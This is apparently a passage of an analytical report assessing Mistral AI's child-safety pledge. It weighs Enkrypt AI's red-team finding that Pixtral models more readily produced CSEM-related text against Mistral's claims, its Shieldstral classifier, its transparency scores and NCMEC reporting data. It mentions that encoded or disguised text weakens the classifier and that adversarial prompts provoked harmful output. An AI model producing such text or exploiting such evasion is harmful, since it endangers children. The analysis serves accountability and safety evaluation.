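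It is harder to tell how accurate the classifier's answers would be. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) includes child abuse and child endangerment among the 52 categories of its test for unfamiliar policies, but its main results are averages over all categories. In a validation run, the final combination of models caught 85.7% of the violations. Mistral AI warns in its model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, that encoded or otherwise disguised text can make the classifier less reliable, and people trying to avoid detection are likely to write that way.

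Mistral does not say that it runs Shieldstral on the output of its own hosted models. Mistral AI's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* describes the tool as "self-hosted only", so customers cannot call it through Mistral's platform either. Shieldstral's existence shows that Mistral has a suitable tool, but not that it has closed the output gap.

Developers who want to protect their users can run Shieldstral alongside a downloaded open-weight model. But it does not put any deterrent into the model itself, and someone looking for abuse material can leave it out.

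Shieldstral's model card has a section on limitations and ethics but none on child safety. An earlier card, Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026), covers basics such as price and how much text the model can process at once. Both cards describe classifiers, so they are weak evidence about Mistral's chat models, where a child-safety section would matter more. But Mistral released Shieldstral two days after the Commission began enforcing the AI Act, so it could no longer say it was waiting for the documentation rules.

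## What outside tests and public records show

The most direct outside evidence is a test of two Mistral models that read images as well as text, Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12B. Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI safety tools, published the results on 8 May 2025, about two weeks after Mistral's first reporting year ended. Enkrypt AI (2025) found that both models were 60 times more prone to produce CSEM-related text than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

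### What the 60-fold figure means

Davies reports in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* that the testers used 500 specially designed prompts. Davies does not say how many of the prompts concerned children, and at one point attributes the 60-fold average to Pixtral-Large alone.

The ratio limits how often the comparison models could have failed, though it doesn't give the Mistral models' failure rate. No model can fail on more than 100% of prompts, so the comparison models must have failed on fewer than 2%, or at most eight prompts even if all 500 concerned children. With so few failures, one more by GPT-4o or Claude could change the ratio a great deal, so 60 is best read as a rough figure. The gap is still unlikely to be chance, because if every model received the same prompts once, a single failure by a competitor would imply about 60 by a Pixtral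 model.

Enkrypt AI sells protection against this kind of failure, so it had a commercial reason to publicise an alarming number. The testers wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers, so the results show how well a model resists deliberate misuse but give little indication of how often such text appears in ordinary use. The test covered only text, and the term "CSEM-related" is looser than the pledge's definition of CSEM, which excludes advice on committing abuse.

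Davies reports that the testers used Pixtral-Large through AWS Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, and Pixtral-12B through Mistral. Filters on Mistral's servers would not normally protect a model that Amazon runs, so the Pixtral-Large result mostly reflects the model itself and any protections Amazon added.

The Pixtral-12B result is more awkward for Mistral because the answers apparently came through its own service, which screened prompts and images but not replies. Mistral also offered developers an optional safe mode that adds cautionary instructions to the prompt, but Davies does not say whether Enkrypt AI turned it on. If the testers reached GPT-4o and Claude through services that screen replies, those filters, rather than the models, may explain part of the gap.

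### Whether Mistral had assessed these models

Both models date from the reporting year. Mistral launched Pixtral-12B in September 2024. The company names model versions by date, so the "Pixtral Large 2411" listed in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* probably dates from November 2024, and the version Enkrypt AI tested, labeled 25.02, probably dates from February 2025.

So Mistral's claim to have assessed 100% of newly hosted models for CSEM should cover both models. That claim is compatible with Enkrypt AI's result, because a model can be assessed without passing. Mistral also told Thorn that its governance structure ensures a fix is in place before it releases a model with a known weakness, which is harder to reconcile with the test.

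Mistral's evaluations may have missed the weakness because they were automated and Enkrypt AI used newer techniques aimed at models that combine text and images. Or Mistral may have found the problem and relied on a filter outside the model, which the pledge allows. That could explain the Pixtral-Large result on Amazon's service, but it doesn't explain the Pixtral-12B result on Mistral's own service well. The first explanation seems more likely, though Mistral has not published the evaluation results that would show which is correct.

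Mistral told Davies that it had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety and would examine the results in detail. It called red teaming for CSAM "an essential work" and added that "we are partnering with Thorn on the topic". Thorn's spokesperson said the nonprofit was in discussions with Mistral but was not then working with it on red teaming. Mistral may have meant the pledge, which includes a promise to red-team, but its statement suggested more outside help than it was getting.

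### Why outside testing is difficult

Portnoff and Simpson concluded from the pledge's first year that independent evaluation tests more widely and finds problems that a company's own team may miss. They want public-private partnerships that would let outsiders test lawfully, because the law restricts who may handle CSAM. Enkrypt AI's test is a good example of what outsiders can add. It also avoided the most serious legal problem, because asking a text model for abusive content does not risk creating an illegal image.

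Another obstacle is that Mistral's terms prohibit "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of its products and any attempt to get around its moderation. Stanford CRFM concluded that Mistral has no reward programme for finding flaws in its models, has no process for reporting them, and has not promised to refrain from legal action against researchers who act in good faith. A researcher who wanted to repeat the Pixtral-12B test on Mistral's servers would therefore need permission or risk breaking the terms.

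Open-weight models are easier for outsiders to test because researchers can download them and run them on their own machines, which they cannot do with GPT-4o or Claude. These tests would show how a model behaves without any of Mistral's filters, which is the behaviour that matters for people who download it.

### What Mistral discloses

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores AI developers on how much they make public. Its 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index covers one Mistral model, Mistral Medium 3, which Mistral released without public weights in May 2025, just after the reporting year. But much of the index's evidence concerns company-wide policy and also applies to earlier models.

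Stanford CRFM gave Mistral zero on all 20 indicators about training data. Mistral says on its help pages, "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Outsiders cannot learn where the data came from, how much there is, or how Mistral processed it, and Mistral names no third party with direct access to it. Stanford CRFM gives developers examples of full answers. One lists the removal of CSAM images as a processing step, and another mentions matching files against NCMEC's database.

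A zero here means only that Mistral did not disclose something; it may still have done it. Mistral told Thorn more about its filtering than Stanford CRFM could find in public, so the pledge produced some transparency. But nobody outside the company can check Mistral's description against the data.

Mistral published no risk evaluations for Medium 3, named no outside evaluators, and gave no before-and-after figures for its safety training. Stanford CRFM found the child-safety pledge and quoted its promises to stress-test models and reassess old ones, but gave no credit on the relevant indicator, which requires developers to match each risk with the safety training meant to reduce it. The pledge lists Mistral's commitments without describing what it did to any particular model.

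In its terms, Mistral promises not to train on certain customers' data, except data that its moderation flags or that falls under its rules on illegal content. It may use this material to improve its products and enforce its policies, probably by training better classifiers, which need examples of what they are meant to catch. Since Mistral also promised to keep CSEM out of its training data, it would help to know how it separates classifier training from its other training.

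The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a broader and more recent assessment, was harsher on Mistral's safety work as a whole, giving it an F, the lowest score of nine companies. The index has limited bearing on the pledge because none of its 37 indicators deals specifically with child safety. It does cover serious incidents, and the reviewers' file on xAI includes the mass generation of sexualised images of children, while the only incident in Mistral's is a theft of source code and training data. That is mildly reassuring, although abuse in a private chat or on someone's own computer would rarely become a public incident. Mistral answered Thorn's survey but is not among the five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's.

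### How scanning shapes the public count

Mistral reported no CSAM to NCMEC during its first year. National figures show that the number of reports a company makes depends heavily on what it scans and how. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI. Amazon sent more than 1.1 million of these after checking its AI training data, and most of Amazon's reports turned out to be wrong.

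| Reports in 2025 | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All reports linked to generative AI | 1.5 million | NCMEC |
| Reports from Amazon's training-data scans | 1,098,047 | Amazon |
| Reports from those scans that Amazon confirmed as CSAM | 4,376 | Amazon |
| Reports of offenders possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated CSAM | More than 182,000 | NCMEC |

In a letter to US Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) said that human reviewers had found 99.6% of the training-data reports to be false positives, and that it had withdrawn them. Hash matching is usually precise, but Amazon had set a loose threshold to avoid missing anything.

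None of Amazon's reports from the first half of the year involved AI-generated material, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Journalists and lawmakers spent months treating the reports as a surge in AI-generated abuse images. The reporting form has a single "Generative AI" box, which companies tick for AI-generated images, text prompts that ask for CSAM, known files that users upload to a chatbot, and files found in training data.

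Amazon and Mistral made the same promise about training data, but their methods led to very different counts of reported CSAM. Amazon compared files with a list of known CSAM and reported the matches. Mistral used a nudity filter, which was unlikely to produce anything to report. The difference in counts therefore doesn't show that Mistral's data was cleaner.

Amazon's confirmed cases give a rough idea of what Mistral might have found. Amazon scanned "billions of pieces" of public content, so it confirmed at most about two known files per million. If Mistral had collected 100 million images from similar parts of the web, its raw data might have contained up to about 220 known files. The real number could be far lower, since Mistral excludes some domains before collecting data, and the nudity filter would probably remove many of the rest. Mistral does not publish the size of its image data,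 so outsiders cannot make a better estimate.

Amazon's experience also gives some support to Mistral's wish to protect its staff. Its loose threshold left over a million files for people to review. A company that accepted only exact matches would have far fewer to check but would miss altered copies.

### Reading the lists by provider

NCMEC publishes the number of reports it receives from each provider every year. This offers only a limited check on Mistral's answer of zero, because NCMEC counts by calendar year and Mistral's reporting year ran from April to April. Reports from Mistral in the last eight months of 2024 would contradict its answer, but reports counted for 2025 might have been made after the reporting year ended in April.

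An outsider can infer very little from a company's absence from the list. US law requires US companies to report suspected CSAM when they become aware of it. Companies from other countries register voluntarily and make up 23% of the more than 2,000 registered providers. Only about 300 companies filed any report in 2025, so most registered companies filed none. Mistral, a French company, could also report to French police without NCMEC counting it.

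Filing many reports does not guarantee their quality either. NCMEC names Amazon AI Services and Invoke, which also signed the pledge, among the companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offence took place.

NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns against using report counts as a comprehensive measure of how much exploitation happens on a platform. The warning applies especially to open-weight models because, as NCMEC's *Briefly* points out, people can run them without any contact with a central server.

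### No second report so far

On the annual schedule Portnoff recorded, Mistral's second reporting year ended in April 2026. A second report with the same six-month delay as the first would have come out around October 2026. Neither Thorn nor Mistral appears to have published one by early December.

Mistral may not be responsible for the delay, since Thorn collected and published the first round of answers. But companies can publish their own figures without waiting for Thorn. Amazon published figures for 2025 and linked them to the pledge, and Anthropic has released counts for the first half of 2026. Mistral appears to have published nothing comparable.

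The second year is especially important for Mistral because it began just before Enkrypt AI's test. A report on that year would be the natural place for Mistral to explain what it learned from the results and whether it changed its models.

### Agreement and conflict with Mistral's account

The outside evidence most clearly supports Mistral's admission to Thorn that it had not yet brought in outsiders for comprehensive red teaming. Thorn's statement to the press five months earlier is consistent with this, as is Stanford CRFM's failure to find any named evaluator.

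Enkrypt AI's result conflicts most clearly with Mistral's assurance that it fixes known weaknesses before release. Mistral may not have known about this weakness, so the result doesn't prove the assurance false. But if Mistral didn't know, its assessments were too weak to find a problem that an outside company found within months of release, which makes the 100% figure less reassuring.

No outsider has tested Mistral's report of zero detections or measured how much known CSAM its filters catch, how often ordinary users obtain abusive text from its hosted models, or what people do with the weights they download. It is also unknown whether Mistral's current models would do better on Enkrypt AI's prompts. This would be the easiest question to answer, because a researcher could run the same test on a newer open-weight model without data from Mistral.
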